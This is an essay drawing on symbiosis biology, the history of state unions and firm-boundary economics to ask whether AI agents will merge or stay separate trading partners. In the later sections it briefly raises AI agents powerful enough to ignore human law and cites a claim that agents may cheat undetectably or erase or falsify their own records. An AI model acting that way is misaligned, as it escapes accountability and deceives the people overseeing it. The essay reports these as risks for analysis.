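If the hydrogen hypothesis is right, mitochondria arose when two organisms that traded with each other fused. Other biologists think the relationship began as an attack and became a partnership later, with the host swallowing the bacterium as prey or the bacterium invading as a parasite. *Eukaryogenesis* objects that a predator would have had to become its prey's trading partner, a difficult step that partners already feeding each other would not have needed.

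*Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* acknowledges that nobody knows of another case in which bacteria or archaea began by feeding each other and ended up one inside the other. One possible reason is cheating. In the paper's mathematical model, partners that make each other enzymes that take a lot of resources to produce eventually lose out to mutants that stop making them. Partners that live on each other's waste do not have this problem, because a cell gains nothing by keeping waste that poisons it. The model is therefore consistent with the hydrogen hypothesis, but it suggests that only an exchange like this one could have led to fusion.

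Martin and Müller thought the host was a methane-producing archaeon, though *Breath-giving cooperation* notes that later versions of their hypothesis require only that the host depended on hydrogen. In 2015 researchers found DNA from a new group, the Asgard archaea, in deep marine sediments. These archaea have hundreds of genes that had previously been seen only in eukaryotes, and most biologists now believe that the host came from this group.

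Eukaryotes have membranes of the bacterial kind, not the archaeal kind. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* describes models that explain this with two mergers. A bacterium first engulfed the Asgard archaeon, whose membrane disappeared, and the combined cell later acquired the mitochondrion. If so, the archaeon was the absorbed partner, even though genes inherited from it now run much of the cell.

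The host may also have picked up genes from bacteria that never became organelles. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, reconstructed the protein families of the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes and looked for each one's closest relatives. They traced about 4.0% of the families to alphaproteobacteria, 3.3% to Asgard archaea, and 3.9% to Myxococcota and 2.2% to Planctomycetota, two other groups of bacteria. If these origins are right, the host gained almost as many traceable protein families from Myxococcota as from the bacterium it merged with. The genes from Planctomycetota seem to have arrived before the mitochondrion did. An organism can acquire another's abilities without merging with it, much as a developer can distil a rival's model.

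### Two younger organelles

Every known eukaryote either has mitochondria or descends from ancestors that had them, so biologists can't observe the intermediate stages. They can learn more from two younger cases.

*Paulinella* is an amoeba that acquired a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. The bacterium's descendants, called chromatophores, have lost about two-thirds of their genes and have grown to roughly 140 times the volume of their free-living relatives. Each amoeba has two and passes one to its daughter when it divides. Sørensen and colleagues describe an experiment that used drugs to block protein production in either the host or the chromatophore, and showed that the host makes two small proteins the chromatophore needs for photosynthesis. Later surveys found hundreds of imported proteins, most of them from the host's own genes rather than the bacterium's. Some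 copy or repair DNA, which suggests that the host now controls when the chromatophore replicates.

The other case is a marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, which contains a bacterium that turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), by Tyler Coale and colleagues, argued that this bacterium is now an organelle and named it the nitroplast. The researchers separated it from the alga and compared the proteins in the two. More than 350 proteins encoded by the alga were more abundant in the nitroplast than in the alga itself, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Beyond Endosymbiosis*. Some of them complete chemical pathways for which the nitroplast has lost genes. Many also have the same extra stretch at one end, which probably directs them to the nitroplast. Each alga has one nitroplast, and the two divide in step.

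The alga can lose its nitroplast in the laboratory if researchers supply it with nitrogen compounds. Even after some 91 million years of evolving together, the alga keeps the nitroplast only while it has no easier source of usable nitrogen.

Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, count the nitroplast as the fourth independent case in which such a partnership gave eukaryotes an organelle with a new function, after mitochondria, plastids and the chromatophore. The total is higher if it includes the several times one eukaryote took in another that already had plastids. But fusions leave unusually many descendants. The first acquisition of plastids led to perhaps half a million species, and mitochondria are in almost every organism that people can see. All those species go back to a few events, so counting species would wrongly suggest that dependence normally ends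 in fusion.

### Partners that stayed apart, and partners that wore out

Nobody knows how many partnerships to compare with those four. Karnkowska and colleagues report endosymbionts in nearly every major lineage of single-celled eukaryotes, but researchers have studied most of them only in laboratory cultures, where the less essential ones can disappear. Partnerships that ended in extinction are also hard to detect. The proportion that became organelles is surely tiny, but any exact figure would be a guess.

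Husnik and Keeling (2019) described three fates for bacteria that can no longer live outside their hosts: reduction, integration and extinction. Reduction is very common. Aphids live on plant sap, which lacks some amino acids they need, and a bacterium called *Buchnera* makes these for them. The two have lived together for more than 100 million years, at least as long as the alga and its nitroplast, and neither normally survives without the other. Yet biologists have confirmed only one aphid protein inside *Buchnera*. Others may exist, since the main search covered less than 6% of the aphid's predicted proteins, but there was no sign of import on the nitroplast's scale.

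Diazoplasts, which are nitrogen-fixing bacteria inside certain diatoms, are also hard to classify as either separate organisms or parts of the cell. They are close relatives of the nitroplast, and the diatoms inherit them and control their number. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) describes them as permanent compartments of the cell. But a search for imported proteins found only six candidates, and it isn't clear that even these enter the diazoplast. If a partnership can be permanent without large-scale protein import, import may be too strict a test of whether two organisms have become one.

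The bacterium *Hodgkinia*, which lives in cicadas, shows how a dependent partner can become a burden. In many cicada species it has split into several lineages, each keeping only some of the original genes. The cicada needs all the lineages, because together they do what one used to do alone. Some genes are now present in only a small fraction of the cells, and *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* found that *Hodgkinia* does not compensate by transcribing the rare genes more.

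A mother cicada has to put every *Hodgkinia* lineage into every egg. If there were ten equally common lineages and she passed on 20 cells at random, each lineage would have a 12% chance of being left out. With 60 cells, the chance would be 0.2%. Cicadas seem to pass on more cells when *Hodgkinia* is more fragmented. According to *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas*, species with one lineage pass on about one *Hodgkinia* cell for each cell of *Sulcia*, the cicada's other bacterial partner. In the species with the most complex set of lineages, the figure is about 11, so the cicada has to carry far more *Hodgkinia* for the same benefit as before.

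Hosts sometimes escape such a partner by replacing it with another. Weevils have lived with the bacterium *Nardonella* for more than 100 million years. Its genome has shrunk to about 200 genes, and it seems to do little except make tyrosine, an ingredient of the weevil's hard shell. About 20 million years ago, the ancestors of cereal weevils replaced it with a different bacterium. Cereal weevils control the new bacterium with a small protein called ColA, which also seems to act on *Nardonella*, so their ancestors probably evolved this means of control for the old partner. At least one aphid species has replaced its bacterium, *Buchnera*, with a yeast-like fungus, according to *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont*.

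Other partners depend on each other without one living inside the other's cells. Each kind of fig tree relies on tiny wasps to pollinate it, and the wasps can breed only in figs. Figs and wasps have lived this way for roughly 75 million years. Ants have farmed fungi for about 66 million years, and the fungi that leafcutter ants farm today can't live without the ants. Mycorrhizal fungi have supplied plants with minerals in return for sugar for more than 400 million years. Some of these fungi do grow into root cells, but they reproduce separately from the plant.

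### Shared offspring

Time alone doesn't explain why some partners become more dependent than others. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compiles experiments in which researchers removed a beneficial bacterium from its host and measured how much worse the host did. It covers 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi and worms. Among the 54 partnerships with estimated ages, older ones were not significantly more dependent.

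How the bacteria reached new hosts mattered more. When researchers removed the bacteria, hosts that had inherited them from a parent lost 52% of their fitness (their success in surviving and reproducing), while hosts that had picked them up from the environment lost 21%. The bacteria's function also mattered. Hosts lost 43% of their fitness without bacteria that supplied nutrients and 28% without bacteria that defended them against enemies. Hosts depended most on inherited bacteria that supplied nutrients, losing 61% of their fitness without them.

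These averages have big exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* can't live without its bacteria, yet each generation has to collect them from the sea. Aphids inherit one defensive bacterium very reliably but do about as well without it. The size of the effect is uncertain. Once Fisher and colleagues allowed for family relationships among the bacteria, their 95% interval for the difference ran from 68 percentage points in the expected direction to 8 in the opposite direction. The pattern fits the theory, but insects are over-represented in the data, and a comparison of species can't prove what caused what.

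Suppose a host carrying a mild bacterium has ten offspring, and all of them inherit it. A bacterium that multiplies faster leaves its host with only six offspring but also spreads to seven other hosts, so it reaches 13 new hosts while the mild one reaches ten. If bacteria can't spread to other hosts, the faster one reaches only six. Bacteria that can only be inherited therefore benefit when their host has more offspring. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, discuss a second explanation for why inherited bacteria would harm their hosts less, which is that those in one host tend to be close relatives and so have less reason to compete with each other.

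*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for calling a group a new individual. Its members must be able to reproduce only as part of the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts as if it had a single purpose. Many partnerships meet neither condition. For example, legumes can reproduce without the bacteria in their roots, and those bacteria sometimes cheat. *Melipona* bees meet only the first condition. They can't breed outside the colony, but 5–14% of them waste effort trying to become queens.

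Among animals of one species, West and colleagues analyse conflict with a version of Hamilton's rule. An animal can help raise *B* young that are not its own, or have *C* young itself. If *r*ₕ is its relatedness to the young it would help and *r*ₒ its relatedness to its own, natural selection favours helping when

*r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*

Suppose an animal can either help its mother raise three more young or have two of its own. If its parents mate for life, the three are full siblings, so it is as related to them (*r*ₕ) as to its own offspring (*r*ₒ), and both values are ½. Helping scores 1.5 and breeding scores 1, so it should help, which also produces the most young for the family. If the three would have a different father, *r*ₕ is only ¼. Helping then scores 0.75, so the animal should breed instead, although the family ends up with one fewer young. It would help again if that added five young,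 but it would still disagree with its mother whenever the numbers were closer. West and colleagues therefore conclude that greater benefits from cooperation cannot make up for interests that differ. The insect societies that became new individuals had ancestors that mated for life, and the multicellular organisms that did so were made of cloned cells.

For different species, inheriting a clonal partner has much the same effect as close kinship. By this standard, West and colleagues count leafcutter ants and their fungi as a completed transition, even though the two have separate bodies. A young queen founds her colony with a piece of her mother's fungus, so the descendants of the ants and the fungus stay together. A fig wasp's daughters, by contrast, usually fly to a different tree. Some fig trees drop figs that wasps have entered without pollinating, which kills the young inside. Mutual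 need and a way to punish cheats have been enough to keep figs and wasps together for a very long time without making them one organism.

### Who gains, and who still disagrees

Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in 2017 that biologists are too quick to call endosymbiosis mutually beneficial. The host's gain is usually easy to see, but researchers have seldom shown that the bacterium does better inside the host than outside. It loses genes and then can't leave, and the host may replace it when it deteriorates. On this view, many endosymbionts are closer to captives than partners. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, likewise list entrapment among the possible consequences for the smaller partner.

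Whether the bacterium has done well depends on what one counts. *Endosymbiosis* (2022) finds it uncertain whether even mitochondria have benefited on balance. Mitochondria are vastly more numerous than they would be if their ancestor had stayed free, but chickens also outnumber any wild bird, and few people would call chicken farming a partnership. Keeling and McCutcheon's argument is strongest for bacteria such as *Nardonella*, which has lost nearly everything and can still lose its place in the host, and weaker for mitochondria, which few hosts have ever managed to live without.

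Even mitochondria still have conflicts with the rest of the cell. In most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. Some plants carry mitochondrial genes that stop them from making pollen, which biologists call cytoplasmic male sterility. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A sterile plant can put the resources it would have used for pollen into seeds, and produces 110, a 10% gain for its mitochondria. But a gene in the nucleus has a one-in-two chance of getting into each seed the plant mothers or fathers, so it goes from an average of 100 copies to 55. Plants have repeatedly evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

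The two sets of genes have shared a cell for more than 1.5 billion years, and their interests almost entirely overlap, since both do badly if the plant dies. They conflict over pollen because it carries only one of them. West and colleagues describe something similar in the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colony members cooperate when foraging but conflict over how many males and females to raise. Fusion removes conflict only where the parts are passed on in the same way. This kind of conflict differs from the "mind cancer" that Millidge worries about, because nothing in the plant has broken down.

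### What carries over to AI agents

The biological evidence favours Dai's second route to consolidation, through copies of one AI, over the first, through a merger of two different AIs. The review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses Queller's distinction between "fraternal" transitions, which unite relatives, and "egalitarian" ones, which unite unrelated partners. West and colleagues note that transitions have been more common within a species than between species. But for AI agents, shared aims matter more than shared ancestry, since copies of one model can work for rival companies.

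The condition about shared offspring applies fairly well to AI agents. Suppose a travel platform includes a translation agent in every copy of its own agent, and nobody else uses the translator. The translator's developer will build whatever helps the platform sell. If the developer also licenses the translator to 20 other platforms, it can prosper even if the first platform fails, so their interests will differ however much that platform needs translations. A translator licensed this way is like a bacterium that can spread to other hosts. Unlike a bacterium and its host, the two companies could quickly align their interests by signing a contract to share their joint profits. This makes fusion easier than it was for organisms. It also makes separation easier, because companies can use a contract to reward and punish a partner much more precisely than a fig tree can.

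Bacteria also could not foresee becoming dependent. No ancestor of *Buchnera* chose to give up its independence, and each gene loss was harmless at the time. An AI agent, or whoever runs it, could foresee the dependence and refuse the first step, or ask for a guarantee before taking it. The random decay that degraded *Hodgkinia* should not affect software, because people can copy software exactly and restore it from a backup.

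Replacement can also happen among AI agents, and much faster. Weevils took more than 80 million years to switch bacteria, but a company can switch AI suppliers in days if both work with the same interface. The shared interface plays roughly the same role as ColA did in the weevil, because it lets the company control a new partner by the same means as the old one.

The biggest difference may be how the stronger side acquires the weaker side's abilities. A cell that took over its mitochondria's genes still needed the mitochondria, because it could respire only across their membranes. It had to send the proteins made from those genes back to them. A developer that has distilled another company's model does not need the original model to use the abilities it gained.

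## How dependence between states has ended

States can bargain with each other and foresee what they would lose in a merger, which bacteria cannot do. Unlike firms, they usually have no court that could make them keep a promise. AI agents powerful enough to ignore human law would be in much the same position. Many states have also traded with, fought and merged with the same neighbours, so their history is a good place to look for connections between trade, war and merger.

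### Peace with and without a shared government

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues published *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, a study of how people in different countries had stopped going to war with each other. They used the term "security community" for a group whose members can be sure of settling their disputes without physical fighting. Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities* (1998), explain that Deutsch's team distinguished two kinds. In an amalgamated security community, formerly independent states have merged under a common government, as the American states did. In a pluralistic one, the members keep separate governments but no longer expect war, like the United States and Canada today.

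A common government does not guarantee peace. According to *Amalgamated Security Communities* (Harvey, 2011), Deutsch treated the Habsburg Empire as a case of merger without community. Its peoples had one ruler but did not trust each other to settle disputes peacefully.

*Persistent Themes in Atlantic and European Unity* (1958) lists the ten historical cases that Deutsch's team analysed. Six are about how a union formed: medieval England, England with Wales, England with Scotland, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The other four are about unions that broke apart: the United States up to 1877, the Habsburg monarchy, England with Ireland, and Norway with Sweden. The American union was broken for only a few years, until the North restored it by winning a civil war. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 by declaring independence. Some Swedes wanted to fight, but the main political forces in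 both countries opposed it, and the two have been peaceful neighbours ever since.

Deutsch's team found that pluralistic communities were easier to achieve and keep than amalgamated ones. Kupchan (2010) reports in *How Enemies Become Friends* that this is because their members give up less autonomy. They also need to agree on less. E-IR's *Considering its Eurocentric origins, can the Security Communities theory be successfully applied* gives Deutsch's three conditions for the pluralistic kind: compatible political values, the ability to respond to each other's needs without violence, and predictable behaviour. Harvey lists roughly a dozen for the amalgamated kind, including a distinctive way of life, superior economic growth and people who move between regions. Koschut (2014), in *Regional order and peaceful change*, quotes Deutsch's conclusion that the world was not ready to merge national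 governments and could at best hope for pluralistic communities.

The finding may partly reflect how people count cases. A civil war in a union is obviously a failure of that union, but when two independent states go to war, it is easy to decide that they were never a security community. On the other hand, Kupchan points out that scholars tend to overlook lasting peace because nothing happens, so they may also miss successful pluralistic communities. It's hard to know which bias is larger, but a few clear examples are enough to show that neighbours can rule out war without merging.

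Merging may also just replace war between states with civil war. *Domestic Instability and Security Communities* argues that large-scale violence inside a country should disqualify it from a security community, just as war between members would. By that standard, a merger makes people safer only if civil war is less likely afterwards than war between the separate states was before.

Deutsch thought that trade, travel and other contact gradually built up trust, which is close to the *doux commerce* thesis. Kupchan thinks this contact comes later. In his account, a state that faces more threats than it can handle makes a risky concession to a rival. If the rival responds in kind, both get used to holding back, and only then do their societies become closely connected. If he is right, the heavy trade between friendly countries is partly a result of their peace and contributes less to it than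 it seems to.

### Why open trade favours smaller countries

*Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2000) argues that how large a country needs to be depends on trade. When trade barriers are high, a country's borders determine the size of its market, so a large country has an economic advantage. But a large country usually contains more groups that want different laws, languages or public services, and one government cannot satisfy them all. When trade is open, a small group can have its own government and still sell to the rest of the world.

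A simplified example shows how the trade-off works. Take a world of 24 equal regions. Trade with any other region is worth *g* = £100 a year to each person if there is no border in the way, and a fraction θ of that if there is one. Bringing another region under the same government therefore gains each person (1 − θ)*g*. It also makes the government suit each of them a little less, which costs *d*. Taking in another region is worthwhile if

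(1 − θ)*g* > *d*

Suppose the first region that a country takes in costs each person £10 in this way, the second £20, the third £30 and so on. If only a quarter of the gains from trade survive a border, each extra region brings in £75, so it is worth taking in seven, and the world has three countries of eight regions each. If trade opens up so that three-quarters of the gains survive, each extra region brings in only £25, so it is worth taking in two, and the world has eight countries of three regions each.

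The inequality has the same form as Coase's, with the loss at the border in place of the cost of using the market.

People in the example also become far more dependent on foreigners as their countries shrink. Each person gains £400 a year from trade with 16 regions abroad when there are three big countries, and £1,575 from trade with 21 when there are eight small ones. Dependence nearly quadruples, yet people have less reason to merge, because that reason comes from how much the border still costs them.

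Alesina and colleagues tested their model's predictions that the economic benefit of being a large country depends on how open trade is, and that the trade regime has influenced when new countries form and old ones break up. They found support for both. The broad trend also fits, as the number of independent countries rose from about 75 just after the Second World War to more than 190 by the end of the century, while governments cut tariffs heavily.

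That trend is weak evidence on its own. Most of the new countries were former colonies or pieces of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and their people had other reasons to want independence. Causation can also run the other way. When a country splits, sales between its parts become foreign trade, so a world with more countries will look more open even if nobody has cut a tariff.

In an earlier model, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) likewise found that economic integration increases the number of countries. They also found that democratisation leads to secessions, presumably because an elected government finds it harder than an emperor does to ignore a distant province that wants to leave. But voters tend to create too many countries, because a province that leaves gets a government more to its taste and has no reason to care that fewer taxpayers remain to pay for the old one.

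### The German customs union

The model describes small countries that trade peacefully. Nineteenth-century Germany is a harder test, because its states could also conquer each other.

Germany had 39 states after the Napoleonic Wars, and most of them relied on customs duties for income. Early in the 19th century, officials inspected and taxed a shipment from Königsberg to Cologne about 80 times. Prussia abolished its internal tariffs in 1818 and invited its neighbours to join its system, but many feared that Prussia would dominate them. In 1828 Bavaria and Württemberg formed a customs union, and Saxony, Hanover and a group of smaller states formed another, which never put any measures into effect. Most of its members soon joined Prussia's system. The combined customs union, the *Zollverein*, began on 1 January 1834 and included most of the German states within two years, but Austria stayed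 outside it.

Economic historians commonly think Prussia's main motive was to save money on collecting customs, since one outer border needs fewer officials than dozens of inner ones. Prussia also wanted to reduce Austria's influence in Germany. The smaller states evidently thought the bigger market was worth the risk that had worried them in 1828.

In June 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war over which of them would lead Germany. Bavaria, Saxony, Württemberg, Baden, Hanover and several other members of the customs union took Austria's side, though most of them had traded freely with Prussia for about thirty years. Prussia won in less than six weeks and annexed four of its customs partners: Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt. That August, it signed a treaty with fifteen smaller northern states that put their armed forces under the Prussian king. The southern states stayed independent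 until 1871, when they joined the new German Empire after fighting France alongside Prussia.

This case is evidence against *doux commerce*, the idea that trade promotes peace. The customs union's members had a lot of trade to lose and fought anyway. Leadership of Germany mattered more to them, and neither Prussia nor Austria could guarantee how it would behave after winning, a commitment problem of the kind that often leads to war. But one war can't show that trade has no effect, and the states might have fought sooner without the customs union.

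The German customs union probably made unification easier by getting governments used to working with Prussia and without Austria, but it did not make political union necessary. After 32 years of free trade, its members still had no political union in 1866, when a short war produced most of one within months. The two unions also never had the same members. Luxembourg belonged to the customs union from 1842 to 1919 without ever becoming part of the empire, and Hamburg belonged to the empire from the start but stayed out of the customs union until 1888.

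Kupchan counts German unification as a peaceful merger, arguing that the states mainly fought outsiders such as Austria and France, and that the final agreements were mostly consensual. It is hard to describe Hanover's case this way, because Hanover fought Prussia, lost, and disappeared as a state. In the terms used for AI agents, Prussia absorbed Hanover and merged with Bavaria, though Bavaria consented only four years after losing a war to Prussia.

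In 1866, command of the armies changed. Harvey argues that combining forces is generally the decisive step in states becoming a single state, and that a union is unstable when several authorities keep their own forces. For AI agents, the equivalent of military command would be control of whatever they could use to resist each other, such as computers, money and access to important systems. Agents that share a marketplace have not merged if they each keep control of these resources. If they handed over that control, they would no longer have the means to back out.

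### The European Union

The European Union is a much deeper economic union than the *Zollverein* was. Goods, money and workers move freely between its members, most of them share a currency, and EU law overrides national law in the areas it covers. But the members still have their own armies, set most of their own taxes and run their own foreign policies. E-IR calls the EU the largest pluralistic security community in history.

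In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had pooled control of two industries. He predicted that integration would spread to other areas, a process he called "spillover". For example, a common market in steel works badly if each country sets its own railway charges, so steelmakers would ask for a common transport policy, and that policy would create a need for others. Companies and trade unions would take their demands to the new central institutions and, in time, shift their loyalties to them.

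Haas was largely right about economic policy. The six countries went from integrating coal and steel to a full customs union by 1968, and members later added a single market and a common currency. He was wrong about loyalty, which stayed mostly national, and by the mid-1970s he had concluded that his theory no longer fitted western Europe. In 2011 Harvey thought the EU was beginning to move from military cooperation to integration, but its members still command their own forces.

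Haas's theory predicts that integration leads to more integration, and the model of Alesina and colleagues predicts that it makes small countries more viable. Europe suggests that both can be true, though they seem to conflict. A common market needs some common government, because somebody has to write and enforce the many shared rules that make borders easy to cross. Once that market exists, countries have less to gain from a full merger. When the Czechs and Slovaks divided their country peacefully in 1993, they kept a customs union with each other, so each got its own government and gave up little of its market. Both joined the EU in 2004.

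In 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and Britain left in January 2020 after three and a half years of difficult negotiations. Its exporters lost frictionless access to their largest market and had to fill in customs forms again. Nobody suggested using force to keep Britain in, whereas the attempt by eleven American states to leave their union in 1861 led to four years of war.

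Britain could leave the European Union partly because it still had its own currency, courts, army and tax system, which it needed to function outside the union. Keeping these made its membership less efficient than a full merger might have been, but much easier to end.

### Cheap borders between AI agents

This history weakens the argument that AI agents will merge because they need each other. If trade between agents becomes cheap and reliable, they could come to depend on each other far more than now and have less reason to merge, like the 24 regions after trade opened up. They could also stay at peace without merging, as Norway and Sweden have for more than a century. But trade would not protect a weak agent from a strong one that wanted to take it over, just as the *Zollverein* did not protect Hanover.

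States also stay small partly because their people want different things and one government serves them all in much the same way. A single AI system might serve each group differently at little extra cost. Suppose this cut the loss from sharing a government to a tenth, so that the first extra region costs each person £1, the second £2 and so on. Even with open trade, each extra region still brings in £25. The last of them, the twenty-third, would cost only £23, so all 24 regions would join.

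## Whether AI lowers the cost of trading or of integrating more

Krier expects AI to make it cheaper to trade with a separate partner, while Dai expects it to make it cheaper to run two businesses as one. Both could be right, so whether partners merge or stay separate depends on which cost ends up lower, and by how much.

### When both costs are small

Suppose two partners spend *T* a year on dealing with each other. As a single agent they would spend *A* a year on holding the whole together, and merging would cost them *M* once. If they will always need each other and the interest rate is *r*, merging pays when

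*T* − *A* > *rM*

The left side is what they save each year, and the right side is the interest they give up by spending *M* on the merger.

Let *M* be £30,000 and the interest rate 5%, so a merger is worthwhile only if it saves more than £1,500 a year. Two companies run by people might spend £12,000 a year on trading but £20,000 on managing a combined company, so they should keep trading. If AI cuts the cost of trading to £2,000 and the cost of managing a combined company to nothing, they should merge. If it cuts the cost of trading to £1,000 instead, they should stay separate, because merging would save only £1,000 a year.

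A difference of £1,000 a year decides between the last two cases, but it would hardly have mattered when the companies faced costs of £12,000 and £20,000. So showing that AI makes either trade or integration nearly free doesn't settle the question. When both are cheap, a yearly audit or a small tax on sales between companies could determine which costs less.

If AI cut the cost of merging to £10,000, the threshold would fall to £500, and the partners should merge even when trading costs only £1,000. But if merging still cost £30,000 and there were a 5% chance each year that the partners would stop needing each other, they would want a return of about 10% on that £30,000. The threshold would then be £3,000, and they should stay separate in all three cases.

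### Moving local knowledge to head office

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain how AI might reduce *A*. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés. Each of the three puts effort into things no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. As in the property-rights theory of the firm, people try harder when they own something to fall back on.

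Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together, so λ = 1 means that coordination adds nothing. The autonomy parameter α is the share of her effort's value that a manager could still get by running her own café without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

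λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to make her effort more than 60% more valuable. If she could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can also be better when λ is lower than this, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

The condition assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning her café, and its ownership gives her less reason to try, so local ownership is always better. This applies Hayek's argument about the "man on the spot" to ownership.

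AI weakens it by making such knowledge easier to move. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now find this in its sales data. AI systems can also learn experienced workers' habits from transcripts of their work and find patterns that nobody had noticed.

Headquarters also has to be able to process all this information. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

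λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 21 cafés, with α = ½ and λ = 2. If headquarters can handle seven cafés, the right side is 4.65, so the condition fails. If AI lets headquarters handle 17, the right side falls to about 1.9, and central ownership is sure to be better, even though the cafés haven't changed.

However, the model rules out the main alternative by assuming that the two managers can't make deals with each other without headquarters and that only common ownership brings the full gain from coordination. It therefore shows what happens when *A* falls, but not when *T* falls as well. If the managers' AI agents could arrange joint orders and menus directly, the managers might get much of the same gain and keep their own cafés.

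Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that if headquarters' expertise becomes easy to transfer, local ownership may become practical where it wasn't before. For example, a café owner whose AI provides as much expertise in pricing and suppliers as a big chain has less need to join the chain. They still expect centralisation where coordination matters a great deal and managers can achieve little alone.

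Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other exceptions. They think people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, but expect that advantage to shrink. In an economy run entirely by AI, signal delays would still force some decisions to be made locally, even on Earth, for instance in financial trading, where milliseconds matter. Contracts between machines would leave gaps, so a local agent might need the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. Legal limits include competition law, professional licensing, and privacy laws, which can stop companies from pooling data.

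Of these, the legal limits are the strongest barrier to combined ownership. An owner can deal with slow messages by letting a local agent decide. Gaps in contracts favour separate ownership among people because a manager who owns nothing puts in less effort. An AI that worked equally hard whoever owned the café would need only permission to act. In the model, the term 3α would then disappear, and even a slight gain from coordination would favour central ownership.

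Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mainly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to schedule when each branch mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and took decisions about stock away from store managers. Across American retail, the four largest companies' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

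But a chain can open more shops without absorbing the firms it depends on. By 1991 Walmart was also sharing live sales data with its suppliers through a system called Retail Link, and its managers still negotiated with separate manufacturers. Computers made it easier for Walmart's headquarters both to control its own stores and to work with other companies.

### Lessons that one agent can pass to all

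Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives another reason to expect large firms. If each extra unit costs a company less than the one before, big companies can undercut small ones. AI agents could produce this pattern because their work generates data that developers can use to improve them. Human workers also learn from experience, but more data eventually stops helping them, and they can't copy what they have learned into every colleague.

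Suppose the cost of a job falls by a fifth each time a company doubles the number of jobs it does. Two companies that each do 10,000 jobs a year pay £10 per job. If they merge and pool their data, the cost falls to £8, saving them £40,000 a year in total. They would save as much by licensing their data to each other, but neither could get its data back if the other broke the terms.

This gives companies that do the same work a reason to merge. But partners that depend on each other usually do different work, and a bakery's data may not help a restaurant much. Hadfield and Koh think AI could change this, because an agent trained in one field may get better at others, and because keeping many different abilities in one company may become cheaper. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge to combine their abilities or split to divide them. In the model, as the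 cost of organisation falls and different markets come to value similar abilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, so it isn't clear whether customers would be worse off.

They also give reasons why *A* may not fall to zero. Developers can try to build agents that don't shirk, but they can't be sure what a trained agent is really optimising. AI agents may find ways to cheat that people can't detect. And copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

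Small risks like these could decide whether the partners should merge. A 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs £100,000 amounts to £1,000 a year on average. In the earlier example, trading cost £2,000 and integration was free. Adding £1,000 to *A* would cut the saving from merging to £1,000, so the partners should stay separate. But the risk counts against merging only if separate agents would avoid it, and they may not if those agents all run on the same model.

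### Cheaper deals, and what agents do to them

*The Coasean Singularity?* focuses on *T*, the cost of trading. For example, an AI agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and start months earlier than a person would. The chapter predicts significant shifts in what companies make and what they buy, but not whether they will make more or buy more.

But agents may also make trading harder. When an application takes almost no effort to write, employers receive too many to read. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare to get around buyers' agents, and everyone has to check whom an agent represents. Large price differences between sellers remain even though many economists once expected the internet to eliminate them by making search easy. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the registers and records that make people and companies accountable, and that an agent might be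 able to erase or falsify its own history.

*T* is therefore likely to stay above zero as long as the two sides can gain by misleading each other. Better agents would help buyers detect tricks but also help sellers invent them. Merging the two sides' aims would remove the motive to mislead, which is part of the appeal of merging for Dai.

### Companies and their lawyers

Legal work is a useful test because companies can employ their own lawyers or pay a law firm, and many do both. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice for one kind of work that a company needs *q* times a year. A law firm charges *p* each time. Doing the work in-house costs *c* each time, plus a fixed *F* a year for keeping up the necessary knowledge and supervision. If *p* is greater than *c*, the company should do the work itself when

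*q* ≥ *F*/(*p* − *c*)

Suppose a law firm charges £500 to review a contract, while a company's own lawyers could do it for £100 plus £200,000 a year in fixed costs. The company saves money by doing the work itself if it has more than 500 contracts a year. If AI lowers the company's costs to £50 a contract and £150,000 a year, the threshold falls to about 333. But if the law firm also uses AI and cuts its price to £250, the threshold rises to 750, and some companies that used to do the work themselves would now save money by sending it out.

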